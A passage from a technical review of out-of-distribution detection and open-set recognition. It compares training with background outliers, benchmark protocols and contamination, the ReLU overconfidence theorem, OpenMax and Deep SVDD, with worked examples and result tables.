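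Here $y_{\text{in}}$ gives the whole score to the correct class, $u$ gives every class an equal score, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For ten classes and $\lambda = 0.7$, the blended image should get a score of 0.73 for the correct class and 0.03 for each of the others. The network learns to lower its confidence gradually as the outlier's share of the blend grows, whereas plain Outlier Exposure sets no target for images between a known image and an outlier.

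Blending can make up for a background that is too far from the known data, but not for one that has no examples on one side of it. In the one-dimensional example, blending fills the gap between the known data at 0 and a background at 20, including the region at 4 where the letters are. It can't produce anything at −6, because every blend lies between a known example and an existing outlier.

Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied mixing to species of birds and butterflies and to models of aircraft. They trained the network on some of the classes in each dataset and tested whether it rejected images from the others. The training outliers came from WebVision, a collection of about 2.4 million web images, with any birds, aircraft or butterflies removed. All the outliers were far from the known classes and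 all the images to be rejected were near them, a combination in which background data should help least.

Besides ordinary MixOE, they tried blending the logits of the two images instead of the pixels, and they added a penalty on the distance between the logits of a blended image and the blend of the two images' logits:

$$\big\lVert \lambda\, l(x_{\text{in}}) + (1-\lambda)\, l(x_{\text{out}}) - l(\tilde{x}) \big\rVert$$

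This penalty makes the logits change almost linearly from known image to outlier, which discourages sudden jumps in confidence. With $\lambda$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, MixOE reached AUROCs of 0.993 to 0.995 on the three datasets. Blending logits without the penalty gave 0.976 to 0.992, and adding the penalty raised this to at least 0.995 on all three.

The penalty reduced accuracy for the birds, which fell under MixOE from 84.9% to 79.6%. For aircraft, accuracy rose slightly, from 88.7% to 89.2%.

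These AUROCs are remarkably high for species that differ only in detail. Liznerski and colleagues got 0.841 on single bird species, but their task was different, and Shinohara and colleagues started from a network that had already learned the known classes. They didn't compare their network with either one trained without outliers or one trained with plain Outlier Exposure, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to the outliers and how much to the mixing.

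Shen and colleagues also tested plain Outlier Exposure, and mixing had no clear benefit over it on their more general tests. For CIFAR-10, MixOE accepted 13.6% of unwanted images and plain Outlier Exposure accepted 13.8%. For ImageNet, the shares were 70.1% and 61.9%. All these tests present the known classes in much the same conditions as in training, so they don't measure whether a more cautious network also rejects familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions.

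### Known classes and outliers from the same source

Shen and colleagues' own method uses the outliers to learn what unwanted feature vectors look like. The network learns two sets of directions in feature space, one that should be enough to reconstruct the feature vectors of known images and another for those of outliers. The score is the reconstruction error with the outlier directions minus the error with the known ones. Suppose a feature vector is (0.6, 0.8), the known direction is the first axis and the outlier direction is the second. Ignoring the initial centring, the error is 0.36 with the outlier direction and 0.64 with the known one, so the score is −0.28, which points to an unwanted input.

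With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as known data and the much larger ImageNet-21K as outliers, they compared this method with others. The last column gives the share of unwanted images accepted when 95% of known ones pass:

| Method | Outliers in training | AUROC | Unwanted images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | No | 0.767 | 75.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 0.816 | 61.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 0.881 | 49.5% |
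| Two sets of directions | Yes | 0.911 | 36.3% |

Mahalanobis++ measures how far a feature vector lies from those of the known classes. At this scale, using it on an ordinary network, without any outliers, beat plain Outlier Exposure by a wide margin. The networks trained with outliers classified about 76% of known images correctly, against 68.7% for the ordinary network, so some of their advantage over the softmax baseline may come from the additional training itself.

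The new method does best overall, but most of its performance comes from describing the known data rather than the outliers. A version with only the known directions reached an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.701 for one with only the outlier directions. An outlier collection seems to represent unwanted inputs in general poorly and to be more useful as a contrast that sharpens the description of the known data.

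Shen and colleagues also separated far from near unknowns. Mahalanobis++ scored slightly higher than their method on far unknowns (AUROC 0.948 against 0.936), but their method scored higher on near ones (0.885 against 0.815). In the 2018 scene results, by contrast, outliers helped with far inputs and hardly at all with near ones. The size of the outlier collection may explain part of the difference. ImageNet-21K has thousands of categories that resemble the 1,000 known ones, so many near unknowns may closely resemble some of the outliers.

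A further experiment used the standard ImageNet for both groups, with 100 classes as known and 800 others as outliers. Because the images come from the same source, the network can't separate the groups by superficial cues such as framing or compression. Plain Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 0.858 and accepted 69.2% of unwanted images. The method with two sets of directions accepted fewer, 63.6%, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.808. Neither was clearly better, although the method with two sets of directions had a large lead when the outliers came from ImageNet-21K.

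The experiment doesn't include a network trained without outliers, so it doesn't show what the 800 classes contributed. Its test images also come from separate collections of plants and animals, scenes, and textures. The remaining 100 ImageNet classes could have served as near unknowns from the same source. The ImageNet protocols of Palechor and colleagues provide this kind of test.

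## Testing the same network on seen and unseen kinds of negatives

A researcher can measure how much of the benefit carries over by training a network with background examples, then testing it on both new images of the background classes and images of classes absent from training. Palechor and colleagues built three protocols for this comparison, using only images from the standard ImageNet. In their terms, new images of "negative" classes are known unknowns and images of "unknown" classes are unknown unknowns.

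To control how closely the groups resemble each other, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy:

| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 kinds of dog (Chihuahua) | 67 other four-legged animals (red fox) | 166 classes other than animals (bagel) |
| 2 | 30 hunting dogs (beagle) | 31 other hunting dogs (golden retriever) | 55 other four-legged animals (zebra) |
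| 3 | 151 mixed classes (goldfinch) | 97 mixed classes (house finch) | 164 mixed classes (brambling) |

Protocol 1 makes classification hard, because the network has to tell 116 kinds of dog apart, but its unknowns should be easy to reject. Protocol 3 makes classification easy, but its unknowns should be hard to reject, because its three groups come from the same broad categories of animals, plants and objects. The three examples in the table are all finches. Protocol 2 is in between and is small enough to try many settings. Its unknowns include eight toy dogs, among them the Chihuahua, which is a known class in protocol 1.

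The known and negative classes supply images for training and validation. The test uses 50 images per class, all new to the network. Protocol 3 has 7,550 known, 4,850 negative and 8,200 unknown test images, while protocol 2 has 1,500 known, 1,550 negative and 2,750 unknown.

### How much of the gain carries over

Palechor and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, in three ways: on the known classes alone, with a garbage class, and with the Entropic Open-Set loss. The last two methods, which use background examples, both improved rejection of negatives. On unknowns, only the Entropic Open-Set loss had a clear advantage, and only in protocol 1.

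*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) extended this comparison and added AUROCs. The table gives the paper's results with the highest softmax score as the acceptance score. "EOS" stands for the Entropic Open-Set loss, and the last column is the gain on unknowns divided by the gain on negatives.

| Protocol | Negatives, ordinary training | Negatives, EOS | Unknowns, ordinary training | Unknowns, EOS | Share of gain carried over |
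|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.781 | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.966 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.702 | 0.918 | 0.773 | 0.818 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.736 | 0.912 | 0.801 | 0.834 | 19% |

In protocol 1, for example, the AUROC rose by 0.212 on negatives and by 0.085 on unknowns.

These shares may slightly understate the benefit of the training method, because the unknowns started from a higher AUROC and had less room to improve. One minus the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the unwanted image outscores the known-class one. In protocol 1, the Entropic Open-Set loss eliminated 97% of these errors for negatives and 71% for unknowns. It eliminated 72% and 20% in protocol 2, and 67% and 17% in protocol 3. By this measure, transfer looks better in protocol 1 but is still weak in the other two.

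The correct classification rate follows the same pattern. In protocol 3, at an FPR of 0.1, it rose from 0.433 to 0.656 when the unwanted images were negatives, but only from 0.540 to 0.568 when they were unknowns. At an FPR of 0.01, the ordinary network has no usable threshold for the unknowns in this protocol, because it gives too many of them a softmax score of practically 1. With the Entropic Open-Set loss there is a usable threshold, but the network then accepts and correctly labels only 29% of known-class images.

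Even less of the garbage class's benefit carried over to unknowns. It raised the AUROC on negatives by 0.10 to 0.18, but changed the AUROC on unknowns by only about 0.01, lowering it in protocol 2. Part of the difference between the garbage class and the Entropic Open-Set loss may come from how much weight each gave the negatives in training. Bisgin and colleagues gave the garbage class the same total weight as any single known class. In protocol 1, this left the 69,680 negative training images with less than 1% of the total weight. With the Entropic Open-Set loss, every image counted equally, so the same negatives had 37%. Palechor and colleagues, who weighted the garbage class the same way, suspected that this balancing was too drastic.

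### Results with the highest logit as the score

The softmax score discards the overall level of the logits, which may already separate familiar from unfamiliar images in an ordinary network. Bisgin and colleagues therefore also used the highest logit as the acceptance score. The AUROCs on unknowns were as follows:

| Protocol | Softmax score, ordinary training | Softmax score, EOS | Highest logit, ordinary training | Highest logit, EOS |
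|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 0.773 | 0.818 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| 3 | 0.801 | 0.834 | 0.836 | 0.834 |

In every protocol, an ordinary network scored by its highest logit rejected unknowns at least as well as a network trained on background examples and scored by softmax. Some of the gain in the earlier table may therefore come from information already in the ordinary network's logits.

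When the score was the highest logit, background training helped slightly in protocol 1, made almost no difference in protocol 3 and lowered the AUROC in protocol 2 from 0.852 to 0.829. The drop may have occurred because the Entropic Open-Set loss evens out the logits but doesn't constrain their level, which this score depends on. The same training was still very effective on negatives, raising the AUROC in protocol 2 from 0.732 to 0.924.

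The correct classification rate gives a somewhat different ranking. At an FPR of 0.1 on the unknowns of protocol 3, the ordinary network reached 0.540 with the softmax score and 0.519 with the highest logit. Background training raised these rates to 0.568 and 0.558. Background examples therefore help slightly with these unknowns by this measure, although the AUROC of the highest logit shows no benefit.

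A large fall in confidence on unknowns can also mislead, because it may barely improve how well the network separates them from known classes. The averages that Palechor and colleagues report imply that, in protocol 3, the mean highest softmax score on unknowns fell from 0.77 to 0.32 when they used the Entropic Open-Set loss. Yet the AUROC rose by only 0.033, because the ranking of the images changed little. For example, an unknown whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.4 still outranks a known-class image whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.3. On known classes, the average score for the correct class also fell, from 0.77 to 0.68.

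### Differences besides novelty

Besides being absent from training, the unknowns in protocol 1 are much farther from the known classes than the negatives are, since a bagel has less in common with a dog than a fox does. Even the ordinary network, trained without background examples, separated the unknowns better than the negatives (0.881 against 0.781). A boundary that keeps foxes out may also exclude bagels, just as the near background in the one-dimensional example excluded everything beyond it. The 40% share therefore measures transfer from near negatives to far unknowns, and is probably larger than the share that would carry over to unknowns as close as the foxes.

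Most of the unknowns in protocol 2 are also farther from the known classes than the negatives are, but only 21% of the gain carried over, so greater distance is evidently not enough. However, protocol 2 has fewer than half as many negative classes as protocol 1, and its negatives are all hunting dogs, so the two protocols differ in variety as well as distance.

Protocol 3 comes closest to a matched comparison because all three groups share the same parent categories. The match is still imperfect because the unknowns were easier from the start. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.736 on negatives and 0.801 on unknowns.

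The results also come from a single architecture, and Bisgin and colleagues leave open whether other networks would follow the same trends. They report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs. The garbage-class networks give a rough idea of that spread, since the 2022 and 2024 papers describe the same training set-up. On the unknowns of protocol 2, their correct classification rate at an FPR of 0.1 was 0.339 in the first paper and 0.397 in the second. This difference is larger than the improvement from 0.440 to 0.476 with the Entropic Open-Set loss on the same test. The small gains in protocols 2 and 3 could therefore change noticeably in another run, but the gains of about 0.2 in AUROC on negatives are much less likely to.

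### Settings tuned on known unknowns

Background examples can influence a detector even if they never enter its loss, because a developer may use them to choose settings. Palechor and colleagues proposed a validation measure for deciding when to stop training. It is the average of two quantities:

$$\gamma^+ = \text{mean softmax score of the correct class on known-class images}$$

$$\gamma^- = 1 - \text{mean highest softmax score on negatives} + \frac{1}{C}$$

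The last term applies to networks without a garbage class. It makes $\gamma^-$ equal to one in the best case, when all $C$ classes have equal scores on every negative. A network has a perfect measure of 1 if it labels every known-class image correctly with a score of 1 and gives all classes equal scores on every negative.

The choice of stopping point had a large effect in protocol 1. The table shows correct classification rates on unknowns at an FPR of 0.01, first for networks trained for all 120 passes through the data and then for the pass with the best validation measure:

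| Protocol | Ordinary, last pass | Ordinary, best pass | EOS, last pass | EOS, best pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.326 | 0.543 | 0.409 | 0.535 |
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.134 | 0.233 | 0.223 |
| 3 | not reached | 0.239 | 0.298 | 0.266 |

In protocol 1, the ordinary network did best after 20 passes, when it rejected unknowns about as well as the best Entropic Open-Set network. Its accuracy on the known classes was slightly lower than after 120 passes (66.7% against 67.8%). So at this FPR, training on negatives had no advantage over using them to decide when to stop training an ordinary network. In protocol 2, however, stopping early made the ordinary network worse at rejecting unknowns.

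Bisgin and colleagues dropped this stopping rule because no validation measure worked for all the losses, and always used the network from the last training pass. They still tuned several methods that process a trained network's output, such as OpenMax and PROSER, which adds training on artificial unknowns. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of correct classification rates at four FPRs on validation images of the known and negative classes. The negative classes were therefore used both to train the network and to choose the settings. Both uses can improve results on test negatives, while results on unknowns don't have either advantage.

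The Extreme Value Machine uses the distances between feature vectors of different classes to estimate whether an image belongs to a class. On the unknowns of protocol 1, with features from the Entropic Open-Set network, its correct classification rate at an FPR of 0.01 was 0.031, compared with 0.408 for a simple threshold on the softmax score. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that settings chosen on negatives work poorly on unknowns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method also did badly on new images of the negative classes, where its rate was 0.176 and the threshold's was 0.605.

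Tuning on negatives is legitimate, but an experimenter who tunes on the unknowns themselves no longer measures performance on unknown unknowns.

### Overlap between background and test images

A benchmark overstates transfer to unseen kinds if its test images belong to kinds that the auxiliary collection already covers. Removing duplicate images doesn't solve this, because new photographs of the same kinds are still known unknowns.

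*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) measured how far each set of unwanted test images lay from the auxiliary data used for Outlier Exposure, using one measure based on nearest neighbours and another based on the difference between whole distributions. On both measures, detection got worse as the distance grew, for small and large collections alike. One auxiliary set of 300,000 random images closely matched the test outliers in the network's output, and detection with it was excellent. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore reflect a close match between two image collections, and the network might not do as well on images unlike either of them.

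The same dependence appears in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). Outlier Exposure improved detection on most tests with new classes but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits differ so much from natural images. The paper also reports that a ResNet-18 trained with Outlier Exposure performed worse on known classes in changed conditions than an ordinarily trained one.

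### Known objects inside the test images

Test sets can also contain classes that a detector should accept. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, took 400 random images from each of several common test sets for ImageNet classifiers and looked for objects from the standard ImageNet classes, leaving out unclear cases.

| Test set of supposedly unfamiliar images | Images that contain a known class |
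|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping class labels. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and "hay" is one of the standard ImageNet classes. Others come from individual photographs, such as a picture of a zebra labelled "striped" in the texture collection. Comparing class names can catch the first kind of error but not the second.

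This contamination makes detectors look worse than they are. A perfect detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images would also accept about 57% of the Places images, and the benchmark would count all of those acceptances as mistakes. The contamination also penalises better networks. In one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network recognised oranges, a known class, in the background, and the benchmark counted this as a false alarm. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a correct rejection.

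When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, measured false positive rates fell, in some cases by more than half. They fell more for a detector based on distances between feature vectors than for a softmax threshold, so contamination had hidden some of the difference between the two methods.

Contamination thus usually understates performance on unknowns, but it could still exaggerate the benefit of background training. If this training makes a network less confident about partly hidden known objects, the network would get credit on a contaminated test set for rejecting images that it should have accepted.

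Class labels don't reliably reveal overlap either. In several test sets drawn from the larger ImageNet hierarchy, between 20% and 53% of the images belonged to known classes, even though the creators had chosen classes outside the standard thousand. Filtering by label could likewise miss kinds that an auxiliary collection shares with a test set.

To avoid contamination, Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which consists of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image to make sure it contained no objects from the known classes. An experimenter who trains with an auxiliary collection still has to check that collection for the 64 test classes.

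### A test on diseased apple leaves

Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested several methods on a practical task. The known classes were healthy apple leaves and four leaf diseases, with 15,675 photographs in all. Shah used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O as background examples and tested the networks on cars, textures and flowers from three other datasets. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
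|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy margins | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for outliers | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Training with outliers helped on all three test sets, and energy margins reduced accuracy on the leaves by only about one percentage point. But Outlier Exposure still accepted 84.7% of flowers at the threshold that accepted 95% of leaves. Its advantage on flowers also depends heavily on the baseline, because replacing softmax with separate outputs, without any outliers, raised the AUROC to 0.794, close to Outlier Exposure's 0.826. The size of the improvement over softmax is uncertain because Shah gives the softmax AUROC on flowers as 0.415 in the results table and 0.58 in the text.

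The extra class gave nearly perfect results, far better than those for the garbage class on ImageNet. The difference is more likely due to an easier task than to the method's use of labelled outliers. Apple leaves look much alike, and the network only has to separate them from other objects. Shah treats the results as an upper bound because the method uses labelled outliers, but Outlier Exposure and energy margins used the same 1,600 images.

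The network had also learned from ImageNet before its training on leaves. The standard ImageNet classes include sports cars and pickup trucks, so the cars in the test were not entirely new to it. The background examples may have included some cars as well, since separate datasets can contain the same kinds of objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found standard ImageNet objects in about a fifth of the ImageNet-O images they inspected.

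The test does not include a leaf disease absent from training, which may be the most important kind of unknown in an orchard. Training on three of the four diseases and using the fourth only in the test would have covered this case. Flowers are the unknowns in the experiment most like diseased leaves, but a new disease would probably be much harder to tell from the known ones.

### A stricter separation for time series

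Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran a similar test on measurements over time instead of images. They used 158 datasets from two public archives, UCR and UEA. UCR series have one channel, such as a single heart sensor, and UEA series have several. Each dataset in turn supplied the known classes, and the others supplied unwanted inputs.

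Lunardi and colleagues defined near unknowns as datasets of the same type as the known data, and far unknowns as datasets of other types. If the known data are heartbeat recordings, for example, other heartbeat recordings are near and sounds are far. When they tested on near unknowns, they used only far datasets as training outliers, and vice versa, so the network could not memorise features of the test datasets.

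Their detector places feature vectors on a sphere and measures how far a new input lies from the known data. The table gives the percentage of unwanted inputs accepted when 95% of known ones pass:

| Training | UCR, near | UCR, far | UEA, near | UEA, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 12.91 | 2.12 | 6.05 | 3.30 |
| With outliers | 12.56 | 1.90 | 4.94 | 4.21 |
| With outliers and MixOE | 12.54 | 1.92 | 4.88 | 3.03 |

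Training with outliers helped slightly in three of the four tests. In the fourth, which used far unknowns with several channels, it raised the percentage accepted from 3.30 to 4.21. The percentage rose only in a mixed group of less common data types, from 1.32 to 5.55, and fell slightly in each of the five main groups. The near datasets used as outliers in this test were fewer and less varied than the far ones, and blending them with known examples brought the overall percentage down to 3.03. Training with outliers also made the network worse at classifying the known data. The F1 score, which combines missed and false labels, fell from 82.5 to 79.1 on UCR and from 81.7 to 80.7 on UEA.

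Standard Outlier Exposure with a softmax threshold did much worse. It accepted 72.6% of near unknowns in UCR and 76.1% in UEA, while ordinary training with the same score accepted 67.0% and 62.5%. Using far datasets as outliers therefore did not help reject near unknowns in these tests. The distance-based detector did much better, even without outliers.

Even with this separation, a network could learn to reject a series just because it contains copied channels. The networks need inputs of a fixed shape, so Lunardi and colleagues stretched or compressed each series to the length of the known data and, if it had too few channels, copied existing ones until the number matched. Exact copies are easy to recognise, and they can occur in both the training outliers and the test data. A network that relied on them could reject unfamiliar series without learning anything about the measurements themselves,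 which would make transfer in the UEA tests look better than it is.

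## Training objectives that do not depend on background examples

Lunardi and colleagues' detector for time series worked well even when trained without outliers. It rejects inputs that lie far from the known data, and a developer can measure that distance without examples of what to reject. An ordinary classifier does not measure this distance. It is usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log S_c(x)$, which falls when the correct class's score rises relative to those of the other known classes. This loss has no term for regions without training data. The network therefore divides the whole input space among the known classes, and even an input far from all of them falls in one class's region.

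### Why confidence grows far from the data

A linear classifier with two inputs and three classes shows the effect. Let the class weights be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), without biases. The input (0.3, 0.2) has logits of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, which are nearly equal. Multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies every gap between the logits by $\alpha$, so the top score becomes

$$S_1(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1\alpha} + e^{-0.8\alpha}}$$

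| Scale $\alpha$ | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 0.425 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

The classifier has low confidence on the original input but almost full confidence on an input a hundred times farther out in the same direction. This happens in all but a few directions. One exception is (1, 1), along which the first two classes stay tied, so neither score exceeds 0.5.

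Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that deep networks behave in the same way if they use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network cuts the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within region $r$, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $V^r x + a^r$, where each row of $V^r$ belongs to one class. If no $V^r$ has two identical rows, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ with

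$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} S_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof uses a straight line from the origin through $x$. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one. In that region, the logit of class $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is that class's row. As $\alpha$ increases, the gap between the logit with the largest slope and the others grows without limit, as in the linear example.

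The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling. It doesn't cover networks that rescale each input's activations by their own size, as most transformers do. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

The theorem doesn't depend on the training loss, so it also applies to ReLU networks trained with background examples. The equal-scores target can lower confidence wherever there are background examples, but neither it nor dividing all logits by a constant before softmax, a common way to correct overconfidence, changes the limit. However, the result applies only to the softmax score. If every slope in the outer region is negative, all the logits fall as the input moves away, and a threshold on the highest logit would eventually reject the input.

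Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. They then moved the pixels back into the valid range and counted how many images still had confidence above 95%. They compared ordinary networks with networks trained on noise. During the noise training, they searched near each random noise image for the image on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to have low confidence on it.

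| Known classes | Median scale, ordinary | Median scale, noise-trained | Still above 95%, ordinary | Still above 95%, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.5 | $3 \times 10^{15}$ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary networks were overconfident on almost all of these images, even within the valid pixel range. Training on noise mostly fixed this, but scaling the images could still raise every network's confidence to 99.9%, as the theorem predicts.

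### Open-space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) had already described the problem for linear classifiers. In its example, a classifier learns a flat boundary that separates dogs from birds and frogs. The classifier labels everything on the dog side "dog", however far it is from the dogs in the training data, so it labels a raccoon "dog" too. The paper calls the region far from the known data "open space" and proposes a penalty for accepting inputs there.

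Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier accepts an input as the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains the training examples of that class and the accepted open space $\mathcal{O}$. The open-space risk is the share of the accepted volume that lies in open space:

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

A classifier could make this risk zero by accepting only a tiny region around one training example, so Scheirer and colleagues balance it against the training error $R_{\mathcal{E}}$:

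$$\arg\min_f\ \big\{ R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f) \big\}$$

Suppose the inputs are numbers from −10 to 10. Nine of ten training examples lie between −1 and 1 and the tenth is at 5. Count the intervals from −1 to 1 and from 4.5 to 5.5 as near the data and the rest as open space. The classifier may accept any single interval:

| Accepted interval | Open-space risk | Training error | Total, $\lambda_r = 1$ | Total, $\lambda_r = 10$ |
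|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 10 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −1 to 5.5 | 3.5/6.5 = 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Cross-entropy gives no reason to choose the second row over the first. The open-space risk is lower for the second, and the weight $\lambda_r$ determines whether rejecting the gap before 5 is worth also rejecting the example at 5.

The formula requires a choice of what counts as far. According to *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a later version defines open space as everything outside balls of a fixed radius around the training examples. Bendale and Boult argue for measuring the risk in a network's feature space rather than in pixel space. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) objects that only a few shallow models assign class probabilities that decrease in every direction away from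 the known data. It therefore redefines open space for deep networks in terms of their output activations.

Scheirer and colleagues' classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only inputs in the slab between them. This excludes the raccoon if it lies beyond the second plane, but in two or more dimensions the slab still extends infinitely in directions parallel to the planes.

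### How OpenMax revises the logits

OpenMax applies this idea to a finished deep network. Bendale and Boult measure how far an input's logits lie from those typical of each class:

1. For each class $j$, collect the logit vectors of the training images that the network labels correctly. Their average is the class mean $\mu_j$.
2. Measure the distance of each of these vectors from $\mu_j$ and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. The Weibull is a standard model for extreme values, and Bendale and Boult fitted it to the 20 largest distances. Its cumulative probability $W_j(d)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $d$ becomes extreme for that class.
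3. For a new input, take the $m$ classes with the highest logits (ten in the experiments). With $i = 1$ for the highest and $d_i$ for the distance from the mean of the $i$-th class, multiply its logit by

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{m-i}{m}\,W_i(d_i)$$

4. Add up the amounts removed, $\sum_i l_i(1-\omega_i)$, and use the sum as the logit of an extra "unknown" class.
5. Apply softmax to the revised logits. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the highest score is below a threshold.

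The printed algorithm has a decreasing exponential in place of $W_i$, which would weaken the correction as the distance grows. The formula above instead follows the accompanying text, which describes scaling the Weibull probability.

If a three-class network with $m = 3$ gives an input logits of 6, 2 and 1, the ordinary softmax score for the top class is 0.976. If the input is far from all three class means, with $W_i = 0.9$ for each, the weights are 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The revised logits are 2.4, 1.4 and 1, and the unknown class gets the 4.2 that was removed. The unknown class then scores 0.79, so OpenMax rejects the input. If the input were close to the means, with $W_i = 0$, the top class would score 0.973.

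OpenMax can also reject the scaled input from the linear example. At $\alpha = 100$ its logits are 30, 20 and −50. If every $W_i$ is 1 at that distance, the unknown class gets a logit of 26.7, which is higher than the largest revised logit, 13.3.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network, with 50,000 images from its 1,000 ImageNet classes, 15,000 from 360 other ImageNet categories and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than the best softmax threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images, so the overall gain doesn't measure its improvement on ordinary photographs of new classes. Bendale and Boult also used a sample of open-set images to choose its settings.

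Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but only in the space of logits. Because OpenMax starts from a finished network, it can't separate inputs that the network maps to the same place. If an unfamiliar shark produces the same logits as a typical great white, it is just as close to the class mean. They report that OpenMax usually doesn't reject unknown classes that are close variants of known ones. Preventing this overlap would require changing how the network learns its features.

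### One-class training and its collapse

Deep Support Vector Data Description, or Deep SVDD, trains the features to enclose the known data. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Deep One-Class Classification* for anomaly detection, where all known data forms one normal class. The network pulls the feature vectors of $N$ normal examples towards a fixed centre $z$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert F(x_i) - z \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l} \lVert W^l \rVert^2$$

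The second term keeps the weights $W^l$ of each layer small. At test time, the detector accepts an input if its feature vector lies within a chosen distance of $z$.

The loss has a trivial solution in which the network maps every input to $z$. Every input then has zero distance, so the detector accepts everything. For example, let the normal data be the numbers 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, let the centre $z$ be 1, and let the network compute $F(x) = wx + b$. With $w = 0$ and $b = 1$, the distance term is zero and the input 5 lands on the centre. Without the bias $b$, the best weight is about 0.97. The normal examples then have a mean squared distance of 0.03, while the input 5 lands at 4.87 and is easy to reject.

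Deep SVDD therefore omits bias terms and fixes the centre at a point that the network wouldn't produce with all its weights at zero. A trainable centre would move to match the constant output. Deep SVDD also excludes units with bounded outputs, because a saturated unit gives nearly the same value for every input and can act as a bias.

*Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) points out that one of these rules, leaving out biases, may make the network learn worse features. Its alternatives include an extra layer that has to learn several classification tasks with random labels, which is impossible if the network's output is constant. *Flow-based SVDD for anomaly detection* (2021) uses networks that change volumes by the same factor everywhere, so they can't map all the data to a single point. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*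 (2026) still lists collapse as a defect of Deep SVDD. It also criticises the usual way of setting the sphere, which takes the centre from the average output of the untrained network and the radius from a quantile of the distances, because neither choice is an optimal solution to the original problem.

Even without a full collapse, the loss can remove information that a detector needs. Suppose each input has two numbers, and in the normal data the first is always 1 while the second varies between −1 and 1. The centre is again 1. A linear network without biases minimises the distance by copying the first number and giving the second zero weight. This maps all the normal data to the centre, but it also maps (1, 50) there, along with every other input whose first number is 1, so the detector accepts them all. The loss is low for any features that stay constant across the normal data, whether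 or not they change for other inputs.

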